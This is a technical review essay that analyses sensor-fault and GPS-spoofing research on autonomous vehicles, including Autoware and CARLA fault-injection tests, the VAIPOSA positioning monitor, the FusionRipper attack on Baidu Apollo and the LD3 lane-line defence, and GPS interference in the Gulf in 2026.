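When the lidar stopped sending data, the van kept driving until it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. It had no working camera, so losing the lidar removed its main source of position and its only means of detecting obstacles. A complete loss of data should be the easiest fault to detect. At ten scans a second, a check triggered by five missed scans would respond within half a second. The researchers describe health checks in Autoware that can slow or stop a vehicle when a sensor becomes unreliable. But they did not trace the faults through Autoware's modules, so the results do not show whether these checks missed the loss of data or detected it without stopping the van.

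Under severe lidar noise, the van stopped every time without a collision. The researchers describe this as fail-safe behaviour, but the van may have been stopping for false obstacles. Noise of 10 per cent shifts a point at a distance of 20 metres by 2 metres, which could make a parked car appear to be in the lane. A stop of this kind depends on where the false points land, so it offers less protection than a fallback stop triggered by a monitor.

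Noise in the gyroscope signal did more harm than losing the signal. The noise made the van sway from side to side, and the outcomes varied so much that the researchers ran five more tests from each starting point. The van failed in all 25. The paper's summary table lists 15 collisions among them, but its full list of runs has 14, because their entries for the pedestrian crossing differ.

The researchers explain that the filter can work without a turning rate because lidar matches keep correcting the heading, but a wrong turning rate pushes the heading off between matches. If the van takes a right-angle bend in six seconds, it turns at 15 degrees per second. A 50 per cent error, or 7.5 degrees per second, adds 0.75 degrees of heading error in a tenth of a second, which seems too small to cause a crash if the next match corrects it. Autoware also passes its estimate of the vehicle's motion,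 including the turning rate, to the planning and control software, so the noise may have affected the steering more directly.

### Why the van could drive without GPS

The researchers attribute the GPS result to the lidar map. They write that lidar matches dominated the position estimate on this city route, while the satellite position helped mainly at the start and had little influence afterwards. They describe a filter that combines IMU and GNSS data and compensates for faults in the satellite position.

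The current documentation suggests a simpler explanation. In the default setup, the filter receives the lidar match, the turning rate and the speed, but no satellite position. Version 1.11, from an earlier generation of the software, was similar. According to *Localization Architecture*, a proposal on a developers' forum, it determined the position by lidar matching alone and used GNSS and the IMU only to help choose where the search began. If the tested version also worked like this, the van tolerated GPS faults because it was not using GPS, and even an error of a kilometre would have had no effect.

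The same may be true of the accelerometer and the orientation. Autoware's documentation now lists the turning rate as the only IMU measurement used for localisation. The researchers think the filter gave little weight to the noisy acceleration, but the result would be the same if the filter never received it. This is a guess, because the documentation describes a different version. A tester could check it by adding a kilometre to the satellite position and seeing whether the estimate moves.

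The answer determines whether the result applies to other vehicles. In the lane-keeping example, the filter with a lane camera still gave GPS 4 per cent of the weight. A lasting GPS offset of 20 metres would shift that filter's estimate by nearly 0.8 metres, almost the car's whole margin. A vehicle with such a filter could therefore leave its lane because of a fault that had no effect on the van in Coimbra's tests.

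The GPS tests were also short and limited in variety. Each fault ran only once from each starting point. The van always reached its destination within three minutes, so no GPS outage lasted longer than that. The noise averaged zero, so the tests did not include a constant offset or a false signal that slowly moves the position.

### When Autoware needs GPS again

Autoware's localisation loop needs a rough starting position, and Autoware Foundation's *autoware_pose_initializer* describes how the software gets one. If nobody enters a position, the software takes the satellite position, searches around it for the best match between the lidar scan and the map, and passes the result to the filter. By default, a satellite position is valid for three seconds, and the vehicle must be standing still. A check that compares the result with the satellite position, using a threshold of 5 metres, is off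 by default.

In the Coimbra tests, every fault began after the van had set off, so Autoware must already have found its position. The tests therefore left out the initial search for the van's position, which is when GPS matters most. For this search, the default settings give the satellite position a variance of 1 square metre in each horizontal direction, which suggests that Autoware searches mainly within a few metres of it. If the satellite position were 20 metres off, the true position would lie well outside that area, and Autoware might fail to find the van or place it on a different stretch of road that looks similar in the lidar scan.

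Autoware may need GPS again if the matcher loses the vehicle's position during a journey. With the default settings, the vehicle would have to stop and then get a fresh satellite position. In a tunnel, the last satellite position would soon be more than three seconds old, so someone would have to enter one by hand.

### The reviewers' objections

In the published peer reviews of *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures*, one reviewer asked whether the results would carry over to a real vehicle and insisted on a comparison with real data. The researchers replied that CARLA and Autoware are well established, and that they had validated their setup by running it with and without faults. They agreed that real data mattered, but left the comparison to future work and added this limitation to their conclusions. Their validation runs show that the software injects faults as intended, but not that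 the simulated faults resemble real ones or that a real van would respond in the same way.

The same reviewer objected that the findings about lidar, the gyroscope and GNSS depend on the driving software under test and are not results of the fault-injection tool. The researchers accepted this and reworded the paper to attribute the outcomes to the tested configuration of Autoware. The correction matters because a different position filter or a working camera could change which faults are dangerous. The reviewer also criticised phrases such as "likely due" in the explanation of the GPS result and asked which localisation method the software used. The researchers then made the explanation more definite, but they inferred the mechanism from Autoware's documentation and configuration and did not measure it.

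One reviewer asked why the study left out offsets, drift and sensors stuck at one value, and called a single Gaussian distribution rather simple. The researchers replied that this was a first trial and that they could easily add other faults to the tool. A second reviewer asked for precise numerical results, but the researchers declined because they saw the paper as a demonstration of the tool, not an evaluation of Autoware. Without measurements of path error, however, a run in which the van drifted close to the lane edge counts the same as a perfect one.

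### GPS loss and weak lidar matching together

None of the runs combined two faults, although a long, uniform tunnel can block GPS and weaken lidar matching at once. If the software slides a scan along the tunnel's smooth walls, nearly every point still lands on a wall, so the NDT score hardly changes and the vehicle's position along the tunnel is hard to find. The threshold TIER IV describes may not help, because a match in the wrong place can score as well as the correct one.

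Open roads can cause similar problems. In a test of Autoware's *ndt_scan_matcher* on a bridge, using a map with very few features, ordinary matching developed an error along the bridge and did not recover. Lee (2023), in *LiDAR Based Localization on Highways Using Raw Data and Pole Like Object*, found that on a highway with few distinctive features, NDT aligned scans noticeably worse than a method that adds precise models of poles to the map. The Coimbra researchers warn that GNSS can matter more on open highways and in places with few features, which their route did not include.

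On the bridge, Autoware suppressed the error with its regularisation option, which uses the satellite position to guide the lidar match. The option is off by default, according to *ndt_scan_matcher*, the Autoware Foundation's official documentation for the lidar matcher. Turning it on would help on a bridge with a clear view of the sky, but it would also let GPS errors affect the position while the vehicle is moving, so the Coimbra result might no longer hold. The option cannot help in a tunnel, because there is no satellite position.

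Inside the tunnel, the vehicle has to measure its progress mainly from its speed, and as in the lane-keeping example, a small speed error could put its estimated position 10 metres off. It may still keep its lane by matching the walls, but at the exit the matcher would start its search 10 metres from the true position. If it cannot find the right match, the return of GPS does not correct the error by itself, because the default filter does not use satellite positions and a restart requires the vehicle to stop. A supervisor that switches between position sources could handle this better.

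Matos chose permanent faults to simplify the tests and create the most disruptive conditions. But because the faults never cleared, the tests could not examine recovery. He also lists as limitations the use of a single map and the lack of any fault detection or mitigation.

Testing faults one at a time is more of a problem if the faults often coincide. Suppose a car has no GPS for 1 per cent of its driving time and weak lidar matching for another 1 per cent. If the two were unrelated, they would overlap for about a third of a second per hour of driving. If half of the GPS outages happened in uniform tunnels, where lidar matching is also weak, the overlap would be 18 seconds per hour, 50 times as long.

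Testing pairs of faults would be practical with the existing tool. The five targets form ten pairs, each pair has four combinations of silence and noise, and each combination needs five starting points, which makes 200 runs. At three minutes each, that is ten hours of simulated driving. The lidar noise would have to be mild enough for the van to keep moving, between the 2 per cent it tolerated and the 10 per cent at the top of the severe range. Adding a GPS outage to severe lidar noise would reveal little, because the van stops anyway.

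### Earlier tools and the search for dangerous faults

The Coimbra researchers chose their faults by hand, but their review of earlier work describes other approaches. AVFI, presented in 2018, used CARLA to inject faults into sensor data, a neural network's internal calculations and the vehicle's control commands. It measured how often the car completed its journey and how many traffic violations it committed. In 2019, researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere presented DriveFI, which uses a Bayesian method to choose faults that are likely to cause an accident. In tests on Nvidia's driving software and Baidu's Apollo, it found hundreds of safety-critical faults within hours, while weeks of random injection found few or none. In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022), Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli attacked a trained driving network and also injected software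 faults into it, and both caused dangerous decisions. A guided search like DriveFI's would be especially useful for combined faults, because varying the severity, start and duration of two faults soon produces more cases than anyone could run.

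## A positioning monitor tested in simulated tunnels

Autoware's default filter ignores satellite positions while the vehicle is moving, so GPS cannot help it when lidar matching fails. VAIPOSA, a project funded by the European Space Agency (ESA), keeps two independent sources of position and adds a monitor that adjusts the influence of each. Gomez, Griggio and colleagues describe the design and its simulated tests in *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, a paper for the computer safety conference SAFECOMP 2026. They call the monitor a "safety cage", and PNT stands for positioning, navigation and timing.

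One source is satellite positioning software, which computes an absolute position once a second. The other is visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which uses a pair of cameras. Five times a second, neural networks find distinctive points in the images and match them with those in the previous pair, and the software calculates how far the car has moved and turned. A Kalman filter combines the two sources, and the design has no IMU.

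### What a protection level promises

With each position, the satellite software reports a horizontal protection level, which is the radius of a circle around the estimated position that should contain the true position. The integrity risk is the stated probability that the true position lies outside this circle. In VAIPOSA it is 2·10⁻⁹ (two in a billion).

A simple case gives a sense of scale. If the errors in the two horizontal directions are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation σ, the true position lies outside a circle of radius r with probability e^(−r²/2σ²). Setting this equal to 2·10⁻⁹ gives

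r = σ √(2 ln(5·10⁸)) ≈ 6.3 σ

The lane-keeping example has half a metre of GPS noise, which gives a radius of 3.2 metres, four times the car's 0.8-metre margin. σ would have to be about 13 centimetres to bring the radius down to 0.8 metres.

A real calculation also has to allow for faulty satellites. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons*, build on a method from aviation. The software calculates how far the position would move if it left out each satellite in turn, each pair of satellites, or a whole system such as GPS. The protection level must cover the error each of these possible faults could cause. When buildings block half the sky, the position depends heavily on each remaining satellite, so the protection level grows even if the reported position is right.

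The vehicle then compares the radius with an alert limit, the largest error acceptable for its current task. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* proposes three operating states for tunnels: nominal while the radius is within the limit and all checks pass, degraded when the radius exceeds the limit, and fallback when the radius is no longer valid. The most dangerous situation is when the true error exceeds the limit but the radius does not, because the vehicle then drives on without warning. According to *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), the acceptable integrity risk should be based on an analysis of what such an error could cause.

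Gomez and colleagues do not say what period their risk figure of 2·10⁻⁹ covers. If it is per hour, it is five times stricter than Reid and colleagues' limit for localisation, which is one failure in a hundred million hours. If it applies to each one-second position and the errors are independent, the failure rate would be 720 times that limit.

Road tests cannot confirm a probability this small. On the two test routes Hu and colleagues drove, the error never exceeded a valid protection level, though it reached 96 per cent of the level. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is no higher than 2·10⁻⁹ would take about 1.5 billion independent readings without a violation, or 48 years of driving at one reading a second. Successive errors are also strongly correlated, so a real test would take even longer. Hu and colleagues therefore describe their results as consistency checks, not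 validation of the risk figure.

### The cut-off and the gradual weight

VAIPOSA's monitor gives each source a weight between 0 and 1. It begins with a hard cut-off, which Gomez and colleagues write as

G[0,3] hpl < th

Here hpl is the protection level, th is a threshold based on the width of the road, and G means "always". If the protection level breaks this rule, the monitor raises an alarm and sets the satellite weight to 0.

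Taken literally, the formula is violated if the radius is too large even once within three seconds. But the paper describes a similar camera rule as forbidding an image that stays frozen for two seconds. If the satellite rule works the same way, the cut-off comes only after the radius has been too large for three seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres.

The road's width is also too generous a limit to keep a car in its lane, though the rule can help keep a navigation system on the right street. On a two-lane road 7 metres wide, with th set to 7 metres, a radius of 6 metres would pass even though the car could be in the oncoming lane.

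If the radius passes the cut-off, the monitor calculates a gradual weight with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c))), with x = −(current radius) / (mean radius over the last 20 steps)

The paper sets c to −1.5, so the weight is exactly 0.5 when the radius is 1.5 times its recent mean. The transition has a width of α = 1.3 and runs from x = −2.15 to x = −0.85. The paper does not give the slope k, which has to bring the weight close to 0 at one end of this range and close to 1 at the other. If "close" means 0.01 and 0.99, k is ln(99)/0.65, or 7.07, but it falls to 4.53 if the limits are 0.05 and 0.95.

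If the recent mean is 4 metres and the radius rises to 5 metres, x is −1.25, and with the steeper slope w = 1 / (1 + e^(−7.07 × 0.25)) = 0.85. The table gives other values for the same mean.

| Current radius | x | Weight if k = 7.07 | Weight if k = 4.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | −1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 5 m | −1.25 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 6 m | −1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 m | −1.75 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 8 m | −2.00 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

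The paper does not specify how the filter applies the weight w. A natural way is to divide the assumed noise variance R by w. In the lane-keeping example, a weight of 0.5 would double R, and the estimate would move 10 per cent of the way towards the next GPS reading instead of 18 per cent.

Because the formula divides by the recent mean, it responds to changes in the radius, not to its size. If the radius jumps from 4 to 8 metres and stays there, the mean gradually rises towards 8. After seven steps the weight is back above 0.5, and after twenty it is as high as before the jump, although the position is no more certain than it was just after the jump. Only the hard cut-off can then exclude the satellites. Gomez and colleagues chose to follow the trend because the protection level was too pessimistic at the start of a run, before it settled.

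The camera weight is the lowest of three similar scores. It falls to 0.5 when the number of distinctive points drops to half its mean over the last ten steps (two seconds at the cameras' normal rate), or when finding the points takes three times as long as usual. The third score falls when the uncertainty in the software's estimate of the car's movement rises sharply.

### From the tunnel entrance to the exit

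The rules can be followed through a tunnel, again at 15 metres per second.

1. At the entrance, the hillside hides more and more satellites. The radius grows, and when it reaches 1.5 times its recent mean, the satellite weight is down to 0.5.

2. Inside, the radius exceeds the threshold, and the monitor cuts the satellites off.

3. The cameras carry on from the last good estimate by dead reckoning, so the position starts to drift.

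4. If the images stay dark for three seconds, the monitor switches to a different neural network that copes better with low light.

5. Blank walls offer few points to match. If the number drops from 1,000 to 300, the camera weight falls below 0.1. But two seconds later the recent mean is also 300, and this score returns to nearly 1 although the walls are as blank as before. The paper lists a lack of texture among the cameras' main faults, yet none of its hard cut-offs applies to it.

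6. If both weights are 0, the monitor sends a critical alarm to the vehicle's controller. The filter can then only assume that the car's acceleration and turning rate stay constant. If a straight road begins to bend at that moment, with a radius of 500 metres, the estimate is 0.9 metres off after two seconds.

7. At the exit the satellites return and the radius shrinks. It is now far below its recent mean, so once the cut-off clears, the satellite weight goes straight to nearly 1.

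Two of the camera rules are slow for a car that has no other source of position. A camera can be unresponsive for up to ten seconds before the monitor raises the alarm, and the car travels 150 metres in that time. An image must stay frozen for two seconds to trigger the alarm. Because identical images make the car appear stationary, the position estimate could fall up to 30 metres behind during those two seconds.

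Step 2 has a larger gap. The protection level covers only the satellite position, and Gomez and colleagues leave a protection level for the combined position to future work. After the cut-off, the vehicle therefore has no stated error bound to compare with an alert limit, even though it needs one most in this part of the journey.

The paper does not specify what the car should do after the critical alarm. A fallback stop, the obvious choice, would leave the car in a dark tunnel with traffic behind it.

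*Beyond Dead Reckoning* recommends a more cautious return to satellite positioning than step 7. Software would compare several successive satellite positions with the position predicted from inside the tunnel, and then raise their influence gradually. For one direction, the test value is

d² = (difference between the two positions)² / (sum of their variances)

If the tunnel estimate has a standard deviation of 5 metres and the satellite position one of 1 metre, a difference of 20 metres gives d² = 15.4. Chance alone would produce a value above 6.6 once in a hundred times, so the software should reject the position. After a longer tunnel, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the same difference gives 4.0, and the software accepts the position. The check therefore gets weaker the longer the car has driven without satellites, which makes a tunnel exit a good place to send a false signal.

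### Test scenarios and position errors

Gomez and colleagues ran 360 scenarios in CARLA. A program generated them by combining different maps, weather, times of day, routes and locations on Earth. The location affects which satellites are overhead. Each scenario had one injected fault. Satellite faults limited the number of visible satellites, and camera faults blacked out or froze the image on one or both sides.

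CARLA's GPS sensor only adds noise to the true position, so the researchers connected a more detailed satellite simulator. It traces a line from the car to each satellite and weakens the signal if a building, tree or tunnel is in the way. To make tunnels, the team placed concrete blocks over the road because CARLA's maps are hard to edit, according to ESA's *Final Presentation*.

The satellite fault picks a new random set of satellites at every simulation step. A real building blocks the same satellites while the car is beside it, so a real error would last longer, and a monitor that responds to sudden changes might be less likely to flag it.

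The researchers compared the monitored system with each source alone and with a fixed-weight filter. For each run, they calculated the median position error and the root-mean-square error, which is more sensitive to large errors.

| System | Median error, middle run | RMS error, middle run | RMS error, mean of all runs | RMS error, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitor | 1.51 m | 4.86 m | 8.51 m | 83.77 m |
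| Fixed weights | 1.57 m | 6.10 m | 23.39 m | 660.28 m |
| Satellites only | 1.68 m | 20.14 m | 62.73 m | 3,139.90 m |
| Cameras only | 7.18 m | 16.24 m | 68.32 m | 1,094.30 m |

The monitor made little difference most of the time. The median error was almost the same with fixed weights, and even with satellites alone. The monitor helped by reducing the large errors, cutting the mean RMS error by nearly two thirds compared with fixed weights. This gain came mainly while a fault was active, and accuracy before the fault was no worse.

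However, the monitored system's worst run had a median error of 74.95 metres, whereas no run with fixed weights had a median above 22.91 metres. In at least one scenario, the monitor therefore made the position estimate much worse for at least half the run. Gomez and colleagues do not discuss this run, but the monitor may have cut off a source that was still useful.

The comparison may also overstate the monitor's advantage. The researchers chose its thresholds and window lengths by trying values on a subset of the test scenarios, and they do not report results for the remaining scenarios separately. They tested only one set of fixed weights, and better weights might have narrowed the gap.

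Even the good results are far less accurate than lane keeping requires. A median error of 1.51 metres is nearly twice the 0.8-metre margin, though only part of that error is sideways. The team plans to add an IMU and wheel-speed measurements, which should help most in tunnels.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm occurs when there is a fault and the monitor doesn't raise an alarm, and a false alarm occurs when it raises one with no fault present. Recall is the share of faults followed by an alarm within a set time. Precision is the share of alarms that follow a real fault. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision.

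VAIPOSA's final slides describe the monitor's recall as very good and its precision as moderate, with frequent false alarms, but give no figures for either. According to the slides, the monitor also does not distinguish mild warnings from severe ones.

It is not clear how the team counted alarms in tunnels. A tunnel increases the protection level even when the scenario's injected fault is in a camera. The resulting alarm is correct, but it would count as false if the team treated only injected faults as real.

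Precision would probably be much lower on the road, because every test scenario contained a fault and most real journeys do not. Suppose a monitor detects 95 per cent of faults and raises one false alarm every ten hours. In a hundred five-minute tests with one fault each, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about one false alarm, a precision of 99 per cent. On a road where a fault occurs once every hundred hours, it would raise about ten false alarms for each correct one, and its precision would be 9 per cent. A monitor with only moderate precision in tests full of faults would have even lower precision on that road.

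Running many tests at once produces more false alarms. Suppose a receiver tests the signals of 20 satellites every second, and each test has a false-alarm probability of 0.1 per cent. Together, the tests would raise a false alarm about every 50 seconds. Hu and colleagues avoid this by dividing the permitted false-alarm probability among the satellites. For 20 satellites, this raises the threshold from 3.3 to 4.1 standard deviations and reduces the rate to one false alarm in about 17 minutes. The higher threshold also means that somewhat larger faults can go unnoticed.

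The effect of a false alarm depends on how the system responds. When a satellite's measurement fails the last error check, Hu and colleagues' system removes it, recalculates the position and marks the current protection level as invalid, but continues navigating. If every alarm instead triggered a fallback stop, a car with one false alarm every 17 minutes would be useless and probably dangerous.

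### What steered the car

The estimated position does not appear to have been used to steer the car in any of the 360 scenarios. Gomez and colleagues used BasicAgent, a driving program that comes with CARLA, and gave it the planned route. According to CARLA, a user creates this agent by giving it the simulated vehicle, and the agent then follows points on the map. It therefore has access to the vehicle's true position and needs no estimate. According to VAIPOSA's slides, the experiments assessed position quality regardless of the driving controller.

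The car therefore stayed on its route even when the estimate was 80 metres away. The driving was tested in open loop, although the simulator supports closed-loop tests. The results contain no lane departures, collisions or fallback stops, and cannot show whether the monitor would have prevented any.

The results could be better or worse if the car steered by the position estimate. A small error might do little harm if the controller corrected it slowly. A sudden correction could do more, and the researchers report that their filter can produce a path with jumps. The conventional path-following controller in Sabaa and Emam's study would respond to a one-metre sideways jump with a command more than seven times the steering's maximum rate. Cameras alone gave a smoother path. The middle camera-only run had an RMS error of 0.42 metres in the car's movement from one estimate to the next, compared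 with 0.89 metres with the monitor.

The researchers could make the test closed-loop with few changes. They would pass the combined position to a controller that has no access to the true position, connect the critical alarm to a fallback stop, and repeat the same scenarios. They acknowledge that they evaluated the monitor only in simulation and on a small set of faults, and they plan tests with real hardware and real driving data.

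### An earlier US project to detect degraded sensors

Between 2021 and 2023, a project funded by the US Department of Transportation tried using trained neural networks, instead of hand-written rules, to detect degraded sensors. The team selected 100 events, mostly crashes and near-crashes, from 5.5 million recorded trips by ordinary drivers (Darab and Witcher, 2023, *Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems*). The events differed in weather, road shape, lane and traffic. The team rebuilt them in a simulator and varied speeds, positions and lane changes to produce more than 1,000 simulated events.

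The researchers measured how a real lidar and radar performed on a test track in dry and rainy weather, then added similar errors to the simulated data. They also degraded the simulated GPS, but left out cameras. A network then had to tell rain-degraded signals from ordinary background noise.

The network was right in 70.4 per cent of cases. The data included a normal and a degraded version of each event, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Huggins (2022), in *ADS Sensor Degradation Testing, Modeling, and Detection*, says the figure was low partly because the rain varied continuously from none to a tropical storm, while the network's output was only yes or no, and it often classified light rain as no rain.

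A second network, DeepPOSE, estimated the car's path from its gyroscopes and accelerometers and compared it with the GPS path. This failed in rain because the network's own error was at least as large as the GPS error it was meant to detect. It did better when the GPS position wandered randomly around the true one, detecting the problem in 16 of 20 trips. With so few trips, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent.

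To avoid false alarms, DeepPOSE raised an alarm only if the disagreement lasted five seconds. A three-second wait detected the same share of faults but raised more false alarms. Both waits are longer than the team's target of less than one second, which it based on recorded crashes in which most drivers began to react less than a second before impact. The first network also reacted too slowly, and the team stopped that test after 44 events.

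The one-second target suits a sudden obstacle better than a slow position error. In the tunnel from the lane-keeping example, a five-second wait would be slightly too long for the half-degree heading error, but it would leave the car more than half a minute to respond to the gyroscope bias.

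## Jammed and falsified GPS: experiments and the Gulf in 2026

The monitors in VAIPOSA and the US project check for satellite positions that are missing, uncertain or inconsistent with the car's own motion. But a receiver that picks up false signals may report a steady, plausible position with its usual confidence level. This can do more harm than losing GPS, because sensor fusion gives weight to any source that appears reliable.

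During an outage, the filter in the lane-keeping example can only carry out the first step of each update, which adds 0.01 m² to its error variance every second. After 30 seconds, its estimated error has grown from 0.21 to 0.59 metres, and a monitor could respond by slowing the car or triggering a fallback stop. But if false signals place the car 1 metre too far left, the estimated error stays at 0.21 metres while the car moves a metre to the right, over the line.

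Many filters reject outliers with the d² test described for tunnel exits, which divides a squared difference by its expected variance. A common limit is 3.841, which 5 per cent of genuine readings exceed. In the example, the expected variance is 0.305 m², so the test rejects differences above 1.08 metres. It would reject a false position in the next street but accept more than half of the readings with a 1-metre offset. A protection level may not help either, because it does not account for a complete set of false signals that agree with one another.

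### False GPS positions in Baidu's filter

A car with lidar has a second source of position, which should make false GPS less dangerous. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does, using an attack called FusionRipper on the fusion software of Apollo, the driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's filter combines a GPS position once a second, a lidar map match five times a second and IMU readings 200 times a second. In Baidu's own road tests, the filter's position error was about 5 centimetres.

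The researchers altered the GPS positions in six recorded drives, one from California and five from South Korea, and ran the filter on the altered data without broadcasting any signals. The Korean recordings came without a lidar map, so the filter received the car's true position in place of the lidar match. That substitution should have made the filter harder to mislead.

An attempt succeeded if it moved the fused position far enough sideways to send the car off the road or into the oncoming lane. Driving off the road required a shift of 0.9 metres on local roads and 1.9 metres on highways, while entering the oncoming lane required 2.4 and 2.9 metres. As in the lane-keeping example, the real car would move about the same distance in the opposite direction.

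Fusion protected the car most of the time. For each ten-second stretch of the Californian drive, the researchers searched for the most harmful false positions. In 76 per cent of the stretches, even these moved the fused position by less than 0.9 metres, but in 14 per cent they moved it by more than 2 metres. On an artificial drive with noise-free sensors, the largest movement was less than 8 centimetres. This filter would therefore have done extremely well in a simulator with clean sensor data.

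Ordinary sensor noise explains much of the difference. When lidar matching is less certain than usual, the filter gives GPS more weight. False GPS readings can then pull the position estimate so far off that the filter rejects correct lidar matches as outliers.

With the best settings for each drive, FusionRipper moved the fused position past the off-road limit from at least 97 per cent of starting points, and past the oncoming-lane limit from at least 91.3 per cent. Each attempt could last up to two minutes, and successful ones took less than 35 seconds on average. These rates overstate what an attacker could expect, because the researchers chose the settings after trying many on the same drive. When they chose settings using other drives, the average success rates were 84 and 81 per cent. They also assumed that an attacker could control the receiver's position to within several centimetres.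 Tripling this positioning error reduced success on the Californian drive from 98 and 97 per cent to 84 and 74 per cent.

Most of these tests were open-loop. When the researchers calculated how Apollo's steering would change later sensor readings, the attack's success rates on the Californian drive were still 97 and 94 per cent. They also tested the attack on the complete Apollo software in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. Because of the cost and the laws on GPS spoofing, they did not try it on a real car. Apollo's was the only industrial filter they could obtain, and the versions they tested are now at least six years old, so the results do not show how other companies' cars or Baidu's current ones would respond.

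### Random and worst-case errors

Shen and colleagues also fed the filter random false positions, each up to 10 metres to one side of the car. They repeated this 30 times on the Californian drive and did the same with two less accurate filters designed for general robotics. The table gives two figures for each kind of false position: how often it moved the estimate far enough that the car would drive off the road, and how often far enough that it would enter the oncoming lane.

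| Filter | Normal error | Random false positions | FusionRipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Apollo | 0.05 m | 3.7% / 0.2% | 98% / 97% |
| General robotics design | 1.91 m | 97.4% / 92.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Drone filter from ETH Zürich | 1.17 m | 95.9% / 72.5% | 100% / 100% |

The random test exposed the two weaker filters but made Apollo's look robust. It was also harsher than most of the severity sweeps described so far, because all the false positions in a run lay on the same side of the car, with an average offset of 5 metres, while the noise in those sweeps averages zero. Zero-mean noise would presumably have moved Apollo's estimate even less.

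The two tests measure different quantities. Let e be a sequence of errors, each no larger than s, and let F(e) be 1 if the car fails under that sequence and 0 if it does not. A random test estimates the average, and a worst-case test searches for the maximum:

f(s) = E[F(e)]  and  w(s) = max F(e)

If one sequence in a million causes a failure, f(s) is 0.000001 but w(s) is 1. A thousand random runs would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding that sequence. More runs would make the estimate of f(s) more precise but no closer to w(s).

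f(s) is the right measure for errors caused by buildings and weather, provided the simulated errors last as long as real ones. A test against deliberate spoofing has to look for w(s), because an attacker can choose the errors that do the most harm. This requires a guided search, like the one DriveFI used for sensor and software faults. A search that finds no failure does not prove there is none, because it may have missed the harmful sequence.

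### Checking the position against lane lines

In the Apollo versions that the researchers tested, the cameras helped to detect obstacles but not to check whether the car was in its lane. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, added such a check, which they call LD3. It calculates the car's offset from the lane centre twice, once from the fused position and a map, and once from the lane lines in the camera image. If r is the difference between the two, a running total S changes at each check as follows:

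new S = max(0, old S + |r| − b)

The software raises an alarm when S exceeds a set limit. Suppose b is 0.3 metres and the limit is 2 metres. A single disagreement of 0.5 metres adds 0.2 metres to S, and a disagreement of 0.1 metres at the next check removes it. If the 0.5-metre disagreement continues, S exceeds the limit at the eleventh check. A steady disagreement below 0.3 metres never raises an alarm.

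The check uses the fused position because raw GPS scatters enough in normal driving to cause false alarms. After an alarm, the car stops in its lane, since it cannot safely look for the roadside without a reliable position. It brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so stopping from 26 metres per second, the average speed on one of the highway recordings, takes 6.6 seconds and 86 metres. While stopping, it steers by a combination of the two offsets, with less weight on whichever source has recently placed it further from the lane centre.

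Shen and colleagues tested the defence on 562 FusionRipper attempts in four recorded drives from South Korea. It detected all of them before the car touched a lane line and raised no false alarms in normal driving. In four cases the car crossed a line while braking, but it always stopped inside its lane. Detection alone would not have been enough, because when the car braked hard but kept steering by the fused position, more than 75 per cent of the attempts on one highway drive still passed the off-road limit.

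The perfect score on 562 attempts is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all the attempts came from the same four drives. The researchers also varied the alarm settings on these recordings, so the score may partly reflect a good choice of settings. Because they had no images of a car leaving its lane, they added the calculated deviation to the camera's lane measurements from normal driving. A real camera might detect the lines less well from an unusual angle.

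Four drives also cannot reveal rare false alarms. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 drove ten hours a day and had one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the fleet would make ten unnecessary stops in traffic every day.

The researchers then tried the defence on a real vehicle running Autoware in a car park. They added the false deviation directly to the software's position output, so no GPS receiver was involved. With the defence, the vehicle stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre, but without it the vehicle kept drifting until they pressed the emergency button. The vehicle was 1.5 metres wide and travelled at no more than 4 metres per second, from which it can stop in one second. The test therefore provides little evidence about steering through a long stop on a highway.

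The defence needs lane markings, which are often missing at junctions. In the earlier FusionRipper tests, only 15 of 1,813 attempts reached their goal in places without markings, because the attacker could not control when the filter would be vulnerable. The researchers also report good results on a night-time recording and against an attack designed to stay below the alarm limit. They acknowledge that someone who falsified both the position and the lane markings could defeat the check. The check also cannot detect position errors along a straight road.

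No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the FusionRipper test on newer driving software or a real car, but research on detection has continued. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes false positions that move gradually in one direction as much harder to detect than cruder ones, and proposes a detector for them. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a false track can pass a fusion filter if it fits both the car's motion and the road. It proposes comparing the manoeuvre GPS implies with the one the camera and the vehicle's own sensors record. The comparison could reveal a false turn, but probably not a constant offset of one metre on a straight road, which a lane-line check might catch.

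### Interference in the Gulf after 28 February

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, and GPS interference spread across the Gulf. Armed forces jam and falsify satellite signals to mislead drones and missiles, which also affects civilian receivers nearby. Several companies were running or testing robotaxis in the region, so the war became an unplanned test of how their vehicles handled GPS interference.

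The best figures come from shipping, because ships broadcast their positions and analysts can spot impossible ones. Hunt's CNN report, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, gives counts from two maritime data firms. Windward found that interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships on the first day. Lloyd's List Intelligence recorded 1,735 incidents on 655 ships by 3 March, and each typically lasted three to four hours. Daily incidents rose from 350 at the start to 672 on 2 March.

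By these counts, an affected ship had between two and three incidents in those few days, or roughly eight to eleven hours of interference. The GPS faults in the Coimbra tests of Autoware lasted three minutes at most, and the longest outage in the *Wheel-GINS* drives was two minutes. Dead reckoning cannot keep an accurate position for several hours, so a car in such an area would need another source of position, such as a lidar map.

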